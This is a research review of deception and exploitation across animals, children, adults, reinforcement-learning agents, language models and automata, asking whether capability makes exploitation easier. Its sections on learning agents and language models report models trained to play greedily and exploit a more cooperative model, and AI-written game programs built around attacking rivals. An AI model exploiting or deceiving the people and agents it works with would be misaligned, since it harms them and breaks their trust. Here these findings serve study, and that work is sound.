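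One observation often fits several levels. For example, an animal may have learned that rivals leave food alone when it is outside their line of gaze, and so hide food well without any idea that rivals see or know things. Researchers call this behavior reading, as opposed to mind reading. The two explanations make the same predictions in familiar situations and differ mainly in new ones, where the animal has had no rewards to learn from. An animal's first use of a trick is therefore the most informative, but even that rarely shows which explanation is right, because animals carry over habits from similar situations.

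### Hidden stones, distant matings and dodging mice

In 1997, Santino, a male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, began collecting stones in visible piles and throwing them at visitors hours later. In *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, Osvath and Karvonen (2012) described his behavior at the start of the 2010 season, when the only visitors were occasional guided groups. Three times on the first day, he put on an aggressive display before trying to throw pieces of concrete, and each time the guide moved the group back. When the group returned about three hours later, he walked over calmly, stopped to bite an apple from the moat, and threw from close range.

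The next day, after two more failed displays, Santino fetched a heap of hay from indoors, set it down near the visitors' area and put projectiles under it. When the group came back an hour later, he was sitting beside the hay, and he threw without displaying first. Over the season, the researchers recovered 46 unthrown projectiles, 35 of which Santino had hidden: 15 under hay, 18 behind logs and 2 behind a rock. He displayed before seven of his eight throws or attempted throws with visible projectiles, but before none of the eight from hiding places.

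These observations are good evidence of planning, because Santino made his hiding places only when no visitors were in view. Osvath and Karvonen compared 35 out of 46 projectiles with an even split and found a probability below 0.001. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because their test treats every projectile as a separate decision, and 15 of them lay under six heaps. The study also covers only one animal. Santino may have learned on the first day that visitors stay within range when he looks calm. Osvath and Karvonen say that the hiding does not require a theory of mind, since he could have relied on understanding where people look.

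Macaques had a similar reason to hide. In many groups, the top-ranking male (the alpha) interferes when other males mate, and couples mate more often when he is out of sight. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues put screens in the enclosures of two groups of rhesus macaques and two of long-tailed macaques. They moved most of the screens daily so that the monkeys could not learn to mate in one spot. Monkeys that understood what the alpha could see should have mated behind the screens.

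The monkeys rarely used the screens to hide from the alpha male. The researchers recorded 965 sexual interactions between females and lower-ranking males, only 14 of them near a screen, with 6 on the side hidden from the alpha and 8 on the visible side. Instead, both partners moved about five meters farther from him than usual. Monkeys could learn to do this without any idea of what the alpha sees, if couples who mate at a distance are interrupted less often.

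Long-tailed macaques can apparently do better than this. In an earlier experiment by the same team, they took account of what a competitor for food could see. They may have failed to use the screens here because hiding two animals at once is too complicated for them, or because couples so seldom ended up behind a screen by chance that they never learned its use. If the second explanation is right, the macaques had the necessary ability but did not find the strategy while exploring.

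d'Isa and colleagues make a stronger claim for an animal with a much smaller brain. They filmed wild black-striped mice near Warsaw, over a total of seven months, in wooden boxes baited with chocolate cream. A single tube served as entrance and exit. When another mouse came through the tube, the mouse inside sometimes moved to one side of the opening, kept still until the newcomer had passed, and ran out behind it. The researchers counted 21 dodges in 143 encounters, although in 12 of them the mouse got no further than hiding. The mice dodged in 8 of 22 encounters with other species, mostly the larger yellow-necked mouse, and in 13 of 121 encounters with their own.

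d'Isa and colleagues argue that instinct cannot explain this, because a frightened mouse normally runs away from a sound, while these mice moved towards the tube. They also doubt that the mice learned the trick in the boxes, because the first dodges came on day 7 of one study and day 10 of the other, before the cameras had recorded any fights there. They conclude that the mice probably intended to deceive, but call this a hypothesis, not a fact.

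The argument relies on ruling out alternative explanations, but a simple one remains. A mouse could have learned the layout of the box in a week without fighting anyone. It could then have carried out the whole maneuver by getting out of the newcomer's path and running for the exit once the way was clear, with no idea of what the other mouse believed. Even if the mice intended to deceive, they were avoiding an attack, not exploiting a partner.

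### Exploitation with a small brain

The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, is a clearer case of exploitation. It eats parasites off larger fish, called clients, and both benefit. But it prefers the client's mucus, and biting that off harms the client. In 2002, the biologist Redouan Bshary reported that cleaners that often bite also stroke small clients with their fins, without feeding on them. Larger clients that see this come closer, and the cleaner bites them. The cleaner gains by misleading a client that would have benefited from an honest cleaning, so the tactic is both deceptive and exploitative. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues still place the evidence for deception in fish at level 1, because conditioning can explain it.

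False alarm calls also seem to require little understanding. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* (Oesch, 2016) describes low-ranking capuchin monkeys that give predator alarm calls and take food while the others react. Two species of Amazonian birds use a similar trick. Male topi antelopes snort as if they had seen danger, which keeps receptive females from leaving the males' territory. These calls work because ignoring a real alarm can be fatal, so listeners respond even if some alarms are false. The caller can therefore succeed without being cleverer than its listeners.

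Oesch also stresses that researchers have documented few cases of tactical deception, and suggests that group-living animals risk losing their companions' trust if they are caught deceiving. So an animal may be able to deceive but have good reason to do it rarely.

### Killing by coalitions

To make and keep allies, an animal must recognize individuals and remember how they have behaved. To kill as a coalition, animals must act together and judge when they outnumber a victim, but they do not need to know what the victim believes. Male chimpanzees patrol the edges of their territory in groups and sometimes kill members of neighboring communities. In a 2014 paper in *Nature*, Michael Wilson and colleagues compiled 152 observed, inferred or suspected killings by chimpanzees from records of 18 communities. Attackers typically outnumbered victims by eight to one, which kept their risk low.

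Killing can also benefit the killers. In 2010, John Mitani and colleagues reported that one chimpanzee community in Uganda had killed up to 21 other chimpanzees over ten years and then expanded its territory by about 22%, mostly into land where many of the killings had taken place. Because the community gained land, these killings count as elimination.

Elimination does not seem to depend on a large brain. Wolves, lions and spotted hyenas have smaller brains than chimpanzees, and they also kill members of rival groups. Lions can even assess the risk of a fight. In the early 1990s, Karen McComb and colleagues played recorded roars to lionesses, which were less likely to approach if they heard three intruders than if they heard one. Ants have far simpler brains, and their colonies kill one another's workers in large numbers.

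Bonobos are also evidence against the link. Their brains are about as large as those of chimpanzees, yet Wilson and colleagues found only one suspected killing in four communities. The sample is small, but the difference from chimpanzees is still large. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham argues that coalitionary killing happens because groups compete for territory and individuals sometimes travel alone or in small parties, so a larger party can attack them at little risk. On this account, how a species lives matters more than how intelligent it is.

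### Teaching children to lie

Experiments with children can change one mental ability and test whether deception follows. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) used a hiding game. A child hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and chose the cup the child indicated, so the child could win only by lying.

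The researchers selected 42 children aged about three who told the truth in all ten rounds, even though honesty lost them the candy each time. They randomly assigned each child to learn about either mental states or physical concepts. Both groups had six training sessions, one every other day. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes one of the theory-of-mind tasks, in which children discovered that a pencil box did not contain pencils and then had to say what someone else would expect to find in it.

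Afterwards, the children who had learned about mental states lied in about six of the ten rounds on average, and the others in fewer than two, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). The effect lasted more than a month.

This is the most direct evidence that a particular capability can make deception easier to find. Both groups had the same incentive to lie, and none of the children had learned to lie after losing ten rounds. The researchers assigned the training at random, so it probably caused the difference. However, the sample was small and included only children who had not yet lied in the game. The game was also a contest over a fixed prize, so the result does not show that the children would betray someone who was cooperating with them.

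Studies that only measure children's theory of mind and their lying find a weaker relationship, usually a small correlation. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* followed 97 children across three rounds of tests. Inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an automatic response, predicted lying, as did some parts of theory of mind, but understanding false beliefs did not. A child who wants to lie must both hold back the true answer and see that a false one could work, so lacking one ability can hide the effect of the other.

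A better theory of mind does not always lead to selfish behavior. In a study by O'Connor and Evans, which *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites, preschoolers with higher theory-of-mind scores were less likely to cheat in a guessing game. In a study of 66 children, Gao, Chen and Huang (2024) trained the theory of mind of nine- and ten-year-olds and found that they told more prosocial lies, meant to help someone or spare their feelings. Oesch describes an experiment in which most children told an adult with an unattractive facial mark that the adult looked fine for a photograph, and later admitted to someone else that this was untrue. Both kind and selfish lies depend on knowing what another person will believe.

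### Intelligence and the willingness to manipulate

Most adults can lie, but few do so often. In a survey of more than 1,000 Americans that Oesch reviews, people reported fewer than two lies a day on average, and 5% told half of the lies. Since nearly all adults understand that other people can hold false beliefs, something else must explain most of this variation.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) found no consistent link between intelligence and Machiavellianism, a personality trait marked by a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain. It combined 48 samples that measured intelligence along with Machiavellianism or the related traits of narcissism and psychopathy. The results supported neither the "evil genius" hypothesis, that more intelligent people manipulate more because they are better at it, nor the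 "compensatory" hypothesis, that less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for what they lack.

Clearer Thinking reports average correlations between intelligence and the three traits ranging from −0.05 to 0.03. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), a larger meta-analysis of 143 studies, also found no meaningful relationship, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.08. Even a correlation of 0.08 would mean intelligence accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a trait.

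A more recent meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones, however, links Machiavellianism to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (cited in *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress*). But highly Machiavellian people do not seem unusually good at reading others. *Cold hearts and dark minds* combined studies of cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what other people think and feel, and found it slightly lower in more Machiavellian people (r = −0.089, 95% CI −0.145 to −0.032).

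These results concern propensity, because the questionnaires record how people see others and say they tend to act, but do not test how well they manipulate anyone. Two people with the same Machiavellianism score could differ greatly in success. A skilled manipulator might also conceal the trait when answering, which would hide a real link with intelligence. The meta-analyses give little reason to think that clever people are more inclined to exploit others, but they do not show whether clever people are better at it.

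### Intelligence and cooperation in repeated games

Economists have measured exploitation more directly by having people play games for money. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) first gave students an intelligence test. For the main comparison, they placed higher and lower scorers in separate sessions without saying why. The final sessions, which used several games and ways of forming the groups, had 792 participants in all.

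In the prisoner's dilemma, players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other earned 12. After every round, there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 192 points each. A player who defected from the start, and whose partner then never cooperated again, could expect only 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

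Higher and lower scorers cooperated at similar rates at first. As they met new partners and gained experience, the rate rose to between 80% and 90% among higher scorers and stayed at about 40% among lower scorers. Proto and colleagues attribute much of the gap to mistakes in carrying out a strategy. Lower scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them two extra points but risked ending a profitable partnership. When a partner defected, higher scorers were at least as likely as lower scorers to defect in return.

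Intelligence made the most difference where a small immediate gain put a larger future gain at risk. When the chance of another round was only 50%, higher and lower scorers both cooperated little, apart from one unusual session, so the higher scorers were not simply kinder. Both groups cooperated readily in a stag hunt, where a player gains nothing by defecting on a cooperator.

The researchers also ran sessions that mixed higher and lower scorers. Cooperation rose in both groups, and their earnings converged by the end, which suggests that the higher scorers were not profiting at the others' expense. Lower scorers earned about 3.5 points a round less when they played only one another than they did in mixed sessions.

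These players did not know how intelligent their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that disclosing partners' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players put less trust in less able partners. They also tested Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. When the two outcomes were not very unequal, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome. People who cooperate with their equals may therefore become more distrustful or more demanding when they know they have an advantage.

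## Network size and the learning of attack: Gathering and Wolfpack

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues trained agents with smaller and larger networks to play Gathering, the apple-collecting game, and Wolfpack, a hunting game. Their experiment remains the most direct test of the premise that exploitation is harder to learn than cooperation. The results suggest that the premise holds in Gathering but not in Wolfpack.

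### The two games and the agents that played them

In Wolfpack, two learning agents play wolves and chase a prey across a grid. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance of the prey (the capture radius) receives a reward. The reward is higher if both wolves are within that radius, on the reasoning that two wolves can guard a carcass from scavengers better than one. Hunting together counts as cooperating, and hunting alone as defecting.

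In both games, an agent sees the grid up to 15 squares ahead and 10 squares to either side. From this picture, a neural network called a deep Q-network estimates the long-run reward of each of the agent's eight possible actions. The default network has two hidden layers of 32 units each. If every unit connects to everything in the layer before it, the network has about 34,000 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a modern language model.

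The agent keeps a store of recent steps and learns by drawing samples from it. For each sampled step, it corrects its estimate Q of the long-run reward for taking action a in situation s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward that followed, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. An apple first raises the estimate for the step that reached it, then for the step before that, and so on. The reward for an attack must be passed back through many steps, because the shot itself earns nothing and the extra apples come later.

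The agents trained for 40 million steps, in games of 1,000 steps each. To measure defection in Gathering, Leibo and colleagues counted how often an agent fired its beam and divided by the time both agents were in play. This rate includes misses, so it measures attempted attacks. In Wolfpack, they subtracted the average number of wolves per capture from two, which gives 0 if the wolves always hunt together and 1 if they always hunt alone.

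### When an attack pays

Suppose two agents in Gathering each collect an apple every two steps, and one forgoes five apples by spending ten steps aiming at its rival and hitting it twice. If the rival is then out for 25 steps and the attacker collects both shares, the attacker gains 12.5 extra apples. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted loss is about 4.8 apples and the discounted gain about 10, so the attack is a net gain. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is about 3.3 and the gain only 1.6. Even at 0.99, the attack is a net loss if the rival is back within 11 steps. The attacker also gains nothing if apples regrow faster than one agent can pick them.

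Leibo and colleagues found the pattern this arithmetic predicts. When they made apples regrow more slowly or kept tagged rivals out longer, agents learned to fire more. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted, and when the firing rate did change later, it almost always rose. In Wolfpack, the wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the capture radius was wider. Sometimes they met first and then went after the prey, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for the other.

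To see what kind of dilemma each game posed, the researchers took policies from conditions that had produced little defection and from conditions that had produced a lot. They paired these in every combination and averaged the scores to fill in a four-cell payoff table. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. An agent facing an attacker does better by attacking too than by staying peaceful, because two attackers take turns removing each other and each gets some time alone with the apples. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunt, depending on the settings.

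### Three changes to the agent

Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents themselves, one property at a time.

| Change to the agent | Attacks in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More | Less |
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger store of experience | Less | Less |

Only network size had opposite effects in the two games. The researchers explain this by the difficulty of each strategy. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack, it must track a moving target and aim. In Wolfpack, an agent can hunt alone while ignoring its partner, but to hunt together, it must adjust its movements to another wolf. On this account, a larger network favors the harder strategy, so it increases exploitation only where exploitation is harder than cooperation.

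Agents that valued the future more defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because an attack's benefit comes after a delay, and the effect disappeared when apples were very plentiful. Unlike players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents do not reason about a rival's retaliation in later games.

A larger store of experience reduced defection in both games. The default store held the last 100,000 steps, or about 100 games, and the larger one held a million. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering, extra experience of a rival helps an agent dodge more than aim, while in Wolfpack it gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to hunt together. If so, one kind of capability improved defence faster than attack. But a larger store also contains more of the rival's outdated behaviour, so it changes more than the amount of experience.

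The explanation for the effect of network size is plausible, but Leibo and colleagues did not separately measure how hard each strategy is to learn. They could have rewarded agents directly for attacking or for hunting together and measured how long each took to learn, or found the smallest network that could do it. Without such a measure, the explanation relies on a reasonable description of the two games and was fitted to the results afterwards. It also simplifies Gathering, where the researchers acknowledge that the most efficient peaceful policy may also need coordination so that two agents don't go for the same apple.

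The experiment compared only two network sizes, so it cannot show whether attacks keep increasing as networks grow, level off or become rarer again. Both games are small, with two naive learners in each. Hunting alone in Wolfpack is also a weak example of exploitation. A lone wolf may have failed to coordinate, and when the joint bonus is large, hunting alone leaves both wolves worse off. The Wolfpack result is therefore better evidence that capacity helps agents cooperate than that it stops them from betraying each other.

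### What later studies varied

Few researchers have repeated the network-size comparison in social dilemmas. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), a study of a shared orchard, is a partial exception. Its appendix plots the payoffs of agents with a single layer of 5 units playing alongside agents with two layers of 32, but the paper does not discuss the result.

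Researchers have measured the effect of size much more thoroughly in board games. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reviews work by Neumann and Gros on Connect Four and Pentago, which found that playing strength rose with network size as a power law with an exponent of about 0.88. Doubling the network multiplied their measure of strength by about 1.8. But these games, like poker, offer no joint gain to sacrifice, so the result shows only that larger networks find better tactics against an opponent.

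Recent work on aggression tends to vary what agents value rather than how much they can learn. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) studied an apple-harvesting game in which agents can fire at one another. The researchers varied the social network connecting the agents and which neighbors' rewards each agent cared about, but gave every agent the same standard neural network. Aggression varied with these preferences, so two equally capable agents can differ in how often they attack.

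A better architecture can also reduce attacks, even when each attack is well rewarded. *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a game called Jungle, where 20 agents share 12 pieces of food and attacking a neighbor brings a higher reward than eating. Agents with ordinary deep Q-networks averaged 7.35 attacks and a reward of 0.24. The more capable agents, whose architecture combined information from neighbors, averaged 1.14 attacks and a reward of 0.66. Their advantage came from how they handled information about one another, not simply from size, so the result is only loosely comparable with Leibo and colleagues'.

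### Language models in the same kinds of game

Language models learn these games differently, because they start with knowledge from their training. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had two leading models of early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write programs to play Gathering. Ten agents ran each program on a grid with about 120 places for apples. The model revised its program three times, each time using feedback on the program's performance. In one condition the feedback was only the average reward per agent, and in the other it also included measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

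An example from the reward-only condition divides the orchard into vertical strips, one per agent, and adds a detailed plan of attack. Agents finish off wounded opponents straight ahead, turn to shoot them, chase them within eight squares, and shoot anyone very close. An example from the other condition contains no attacks. It gives each agent the squares it can reach before anyone else, and redraws these territories as the agents move.

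Attacking was an easy strategy for a program-writing model to find, because the instructions explained that the beam removes rivals and supplied ready-made functions for aiming and even for exploitative play. The peaceful program needed a more elaborate calculation, which supports Leibo and colleagues' remark that efficient cooperation in Gathering can be hard too. But every agent ran the same code, and the model's task was to raise their average reward, so one agent's gain from an attack was another's loss. The study therefore does not test whether a capable agent would exploit others for its own benefit. The extra measures also made little difference to the harvest. Gemini's programs collected 4.58 apples per step without them and 4.59 with them, while Claude's collected 3.47 without them and 3.53 with them.

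Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open language models to pursue their own rewards in three two-player dilemmas: a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. The models began with cooperative tendencies, but training them as naive learners led them to play greedily in all three games. In the 1990s, researchers had seen very small networks end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The language models reached the same outcome despite their far greater capacity and cooperative start.

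One of the dividing games shows how easy greed can be. Each player states how many of each item it wants, and if the claims exceed the supply, the players receive shares in proportion to their claims. Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 points each to the first player and 1 to the second, and ten books, worth 1 each to the first and 10 to the second. If each player claims only the items it values most, both get 100 points. If both claim everything, each gets 55. If only one claims everything, it gets 105 and the other gets 50. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and the greedy policy takes less thought than cooperating, because a player can ask for everything without considering what the other values.

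The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, when it ran at a low reasoning effort. Piche and colleagues judged the model too cooperative for its own good. Exploitation here follows from training each agent on its own reward in games where greed is easy to learn and rewarded, and it does not seem to depend on a high level of capability.

### More training and harder tactics

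Some tactics appear only after extensive training. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward, and neither team earned points for using objects.

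At first, the agents learned only to run and chase. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to climb in with ramps, and the hiders took only about 10 million more to learn to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they built.

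The default agents had 1.6 million parameters and updated their networks on batches of 64,000 short sequences of play. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, training never reached the stage where hiders lock the ramps away. Batch size here is the amount of data in each update, which differs from the store of past experience in Gathering. The researchers reported no comparison of network sizes for this result.

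Hide-and-seek supports the claim that more training lets agents find harder tactics, including tactics that defeat others. But opponents also adapt. The hiders learned to defend against ramps in far fewer games than the seekers had needed to learn the ramp attack, although the hiders could reuse what they had learned in all the earlier training. The two teams had nothing to gain from cooperating with each other, so none of these tactics betrays a partner. Within each team, greater skill produced more cooperation, as when hiders divided the work of locking boxes.

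### Driving rivals from a shared orchard

In Perolat and colleagues' orchard game, private and joint gain conflict again. Twelve agents collect apples, which regrow faster when other apples remain nearby. The chance that an apple regrows in an empty spot is 0.1 per step if more than four apples surround it, 0.01 if one or two do, and zero if none do. Agents can also fire a beam, as in Gathering, but here a single hit removes another agent for 25 steps.

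The agents' behavior passed through three phases. For about the first 900 games, they wandered, collected apples, and learned not to use the beam because it seemed to bring no benefit. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when acting at random. From about game 1,500, they learned that removing other agents left more apples for themselves. As attacks became more common, the total harvest recovered and eventually rose slightly above its original level, because fewer agents were picking at any one time.

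In this game, everyone did worse when agents only got better at harvesting, and learning to attack partly offset the loss. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used the orchard much less sustainably. Eliminating rivals therefore produced a larger joint harvest than unrestrained picking did, even though each agent attacked for its own benefit. Restraint without attacks would presumably have been better still. A single agent with a small orchard to itself learned to harvest sustainably, so the policy wasn't too hard to learn. Restraint was harder in a group because others could take whatever an agent left.

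Perolat and colleagues compared the returns from attacking and peaceful policies as the mix of the two changed. After 3,000 games of training, an agent got a higher return by attacking than by not attacking, however many others attacked, so self-interest would lead all twelve to attack. The average return, however, was highest when seven of the twelve were peaceful. Some exclusion helped the group, but self-interest led to too much of it.

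Exclusion also benefited some agents more than others. When only one of the twelve could use the beam, it defended a small territory, kept the apples there healthy and collected more than the others. When every agent had the beam and walls divided the orchard into regions, each with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time. On one map with an especially productive region, the others never caught up. An early lead in learning can produce lasting exploitation even among agents with identical networks.

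### Ostracism and safe exchange

Exclusion can also protect cooperators from defectors. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) had two learning agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them disconnect from each other. Each agent scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and the cooperator lost 1. An agent without a connection scored 0. Ostracism meant connecting to a partner that cooperated and disconnecting from one that defected.

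When both agents learned everything from scratch, cooperation did not emerge, even if they could disconnect at every step. This may be because two defectors earn 0 whether or not they are connected, so they cannot learn ostracism from reward. When the researchers fixed one agent to always cooperate, its partner exploited it if neither could disconnect. When the agents could disconnect at every step, cooperation dipped about halfway through training and then recovered. Being able to disconnect only at every second step was not enough. Ostracism strengthened cooperation only when some already existed.

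Agents can also use punishment to compete. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) notes that when agents choose partners by reputation, an agent may gain by punishing a cooperator, because lowering a rival's standing makes the punisher look better. The paper calls this unjust punishment. In its simulations of learning agents, punishment still promoted cooperation overall, and agents cooperated more when they could punish both their own partners and agents who had mistreated others. But populations in which agents punished only their own partners earned more in total, since punishing also reduces the punisher's own reward. When players in larger games can vote to expel someone, it is similarly hard to tell whether they are protecting themselves or attacking.

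Protecting cooperation can also make it more complicated. In the trading game of *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two agents learned to stand at least a square apart when trading, although it would have been easier to meet on one square and swap resources there. One agent drops its resource and waits for the other to do the same, and then they change places, so neither can easily take both resources. The researchers would not have expected such a complicated routine if exchange were the only goal. A trusting trade may thus be easier to learn than theft, but making the trade safe from theft takes more skill.

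### Which strategies need larger evolved networks

Cooperating and defecting differ in difficulty in both Gathering and Wolfpack. But in the simulation in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012), always cooperating and always defecting are equally easy, and only strategies that respond to a partner need extra neurons. Each simulated individual has a small neural network that receives both players' payoffs from the last round and sets the probability of cooperating in the next. The network can have up to ten nodes between input and output that compute, and up to ten that store earlier states. An individual with none of these nodes always repeats its first move.

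The networks evolved over 50,000 generations in populations of 50, where everyone played everyone else. An individual's chance of reproducing depended on its average payoff minus a penalty for each extra node. McNally and colleagues ran the simulation ten times with a repeated prisoner's dilemma and ten times with the snowdrift game, which ranks its payoffs in the same order as Chicken.

Selection favored larger networks most strongly when cooperation was rising above the level expected in a single round. Larger networks could support strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and more forgiving versions that retaliate only after two defections. They could also support false cooperation, in which a player cooperates at first and then defects. Conditional cooperators made it safe for others to cooperate unconditionally. Defectors and false cooperators could then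 exploit the unconditional cooperators, so cooperation rose and fell in cycles.

In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated less on average (rank correlation −0.23), although they also reached the highest levels of cooperation. In the snowdrift game, populations with larger networks cooperated slightly more, but the correlation of 0.009 is close to zero. McNally and colleagues report very small p-values for both correlations, but p-values do not measure the size of an effect, and these may overstate the evidence because neighboring generations resemble each other. Network size evolved along with behavior, so the negative correlation does not show that enlarging the networks would have reduced cooperation. Individuals also did not learn during their lives, except in the limited sense of remembering earlier rounds.

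## Looking ahead and remembering: betrayal in repeated games

In McNally, Brown and Jackson's simulation, always defecting didn't need a larger network than always cooperating. But in a repeated game with a known last round, the most profitable betrayal needs more capacity than cooperation does, and a short argument proves this.

### The last round of ten

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma ten times, with the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). One player uses a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting in every later round. The other player knows this and chooses when to first defect. If it first defects in round k, it earns 3 points in each of the k − 1 rounds before, 5 in round k, and 1 in each of the 10 − k rounds after, for a total of 2k + 12.

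| First defection | Total score | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 | 1 |
| Round 10 | 32 | 10 |
| Round 9 | 30 | 9 |
| Round 8 | 28 | 8 |
| Round 1 | 14 | 1 |

Only a betrayal in the very last round beats steady cooperation, and only by 2 points. Defecting one round earlier gains nothing, and any earlier defection loses points. (The last column measures the capacity each plan takes, in a sense defined below.)

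The partner can follow the same reasoning. If the partner also plans to defect in round 10, waiting until then earns 9 × 3 + 1 = 28, while defecting from round 9 earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30. If the partner foresees that and plans to defect from round 9, defecting from round 8 is better, again by 2 points. This reasoning, from the last round back to the first, is called backward induction. It leads both players to defect in all ten rounds and score 10 each, when they could have scored 30 each by cooperating throughout. It requires both players to know how many rounds there are and each to expect the other to reason just as far.

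Foresight therefore helps a player whose partner lacks it, and hurts both players when they share it.

### Machines that cannot count to the end

In experiments, people often cooperate in games of this kind anyway. Abraham Neyman gave one explanation in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His players care only about their own scores and know everything about the game, but the complexity of their strategies is limited.

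*Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, a later survey by Neyman, measures a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest finite automaton that can carry it out. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its action, and its current state and the other player's action determine its next state. Grim trigger takes two states. The machine cooperates in the first until the other player defects, then moves to the second and defects from then on. Always cooperating and always defecting take one state each.

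In the ten-round game, a machine with nine states or fewer cannot carry out the best betrayal:

1. While the partner keeps cooperating, the machine receives the same input every round, so its next state depends only on its current one.
2. With at most nine states, it must be in the same state in two of the ten rounds, and after the first of these it goes round in a cycle.
3. In round 10 it is therefore in a state it has been in before, and it repeats what it did then.
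4. So it cannot cooperate nine times and then defect. None of the plans left to it earns more than 30, which steady cooperation also earns.

Players with one state cannot retaliate, so each does best by always defecting. If both players have between two and nine states, they can cooperate by playing grim trigger, and neither gains by switching to another machine within its limit. A player with ten states gains 2 points by betraying the other, which makes this agreement unsafe.

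Neyman's theorem goes further by allowing machines with many more states than the game has rounds. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, the game has an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. If 10,000 rounds is enough for the theorem to apply with k = 2, machines with anything from 100 to 100 million states could sustain an average of at least 2.5 points a round. The largest of these machines could easily count to 10,000 if their states were used only for counting. In outline, the proof has the players follow a long, randomly chosen pattern of moves, and keeping track of the pattern uses up the states they would need to count the rounds.

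The limit on size is essential. Neyman also shows that if machines grow exponentially with the length of the game, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as for unlimited players, and the equilibrium outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is again mutual defection. In the ten-round game, a machine with 1,023 states can carry out any strategy, because it can have a separate state for every possible sequence of the partner's past moves.

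Cooperation can survive when only one player is limited in this way, so an advantage in capacity need not destroy it. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to other two-player games and finds that only one machine's size has to grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, provided neither machine has fewer states than there are rounds. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) finds an equilibrium with cooperation in almost all rounds when one player is an automaton and the other a perceptron, a very simple neural network, again under a condition on their complexity.

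A more capable player may not win even when one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The economist Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that a large enough machine can eventually predict a smaller one's every move, but it needs exponentially more states. Against an opponent with 100 states, that means roughly 2^100, or about 10^30. With far fewer, the larger machine gains almost nothing in the long run.

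These theorems support the premise that exploitation is harder than cooperation, but only when the partner retaliates. If the partner always cooperates, a one-state machine that always defects collects 50 points in ten rounds. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every machine size, and because the theorems describe equilibria rather than learning, they can't be used to predict which equilibrium two learning agents would reach, or how soon.

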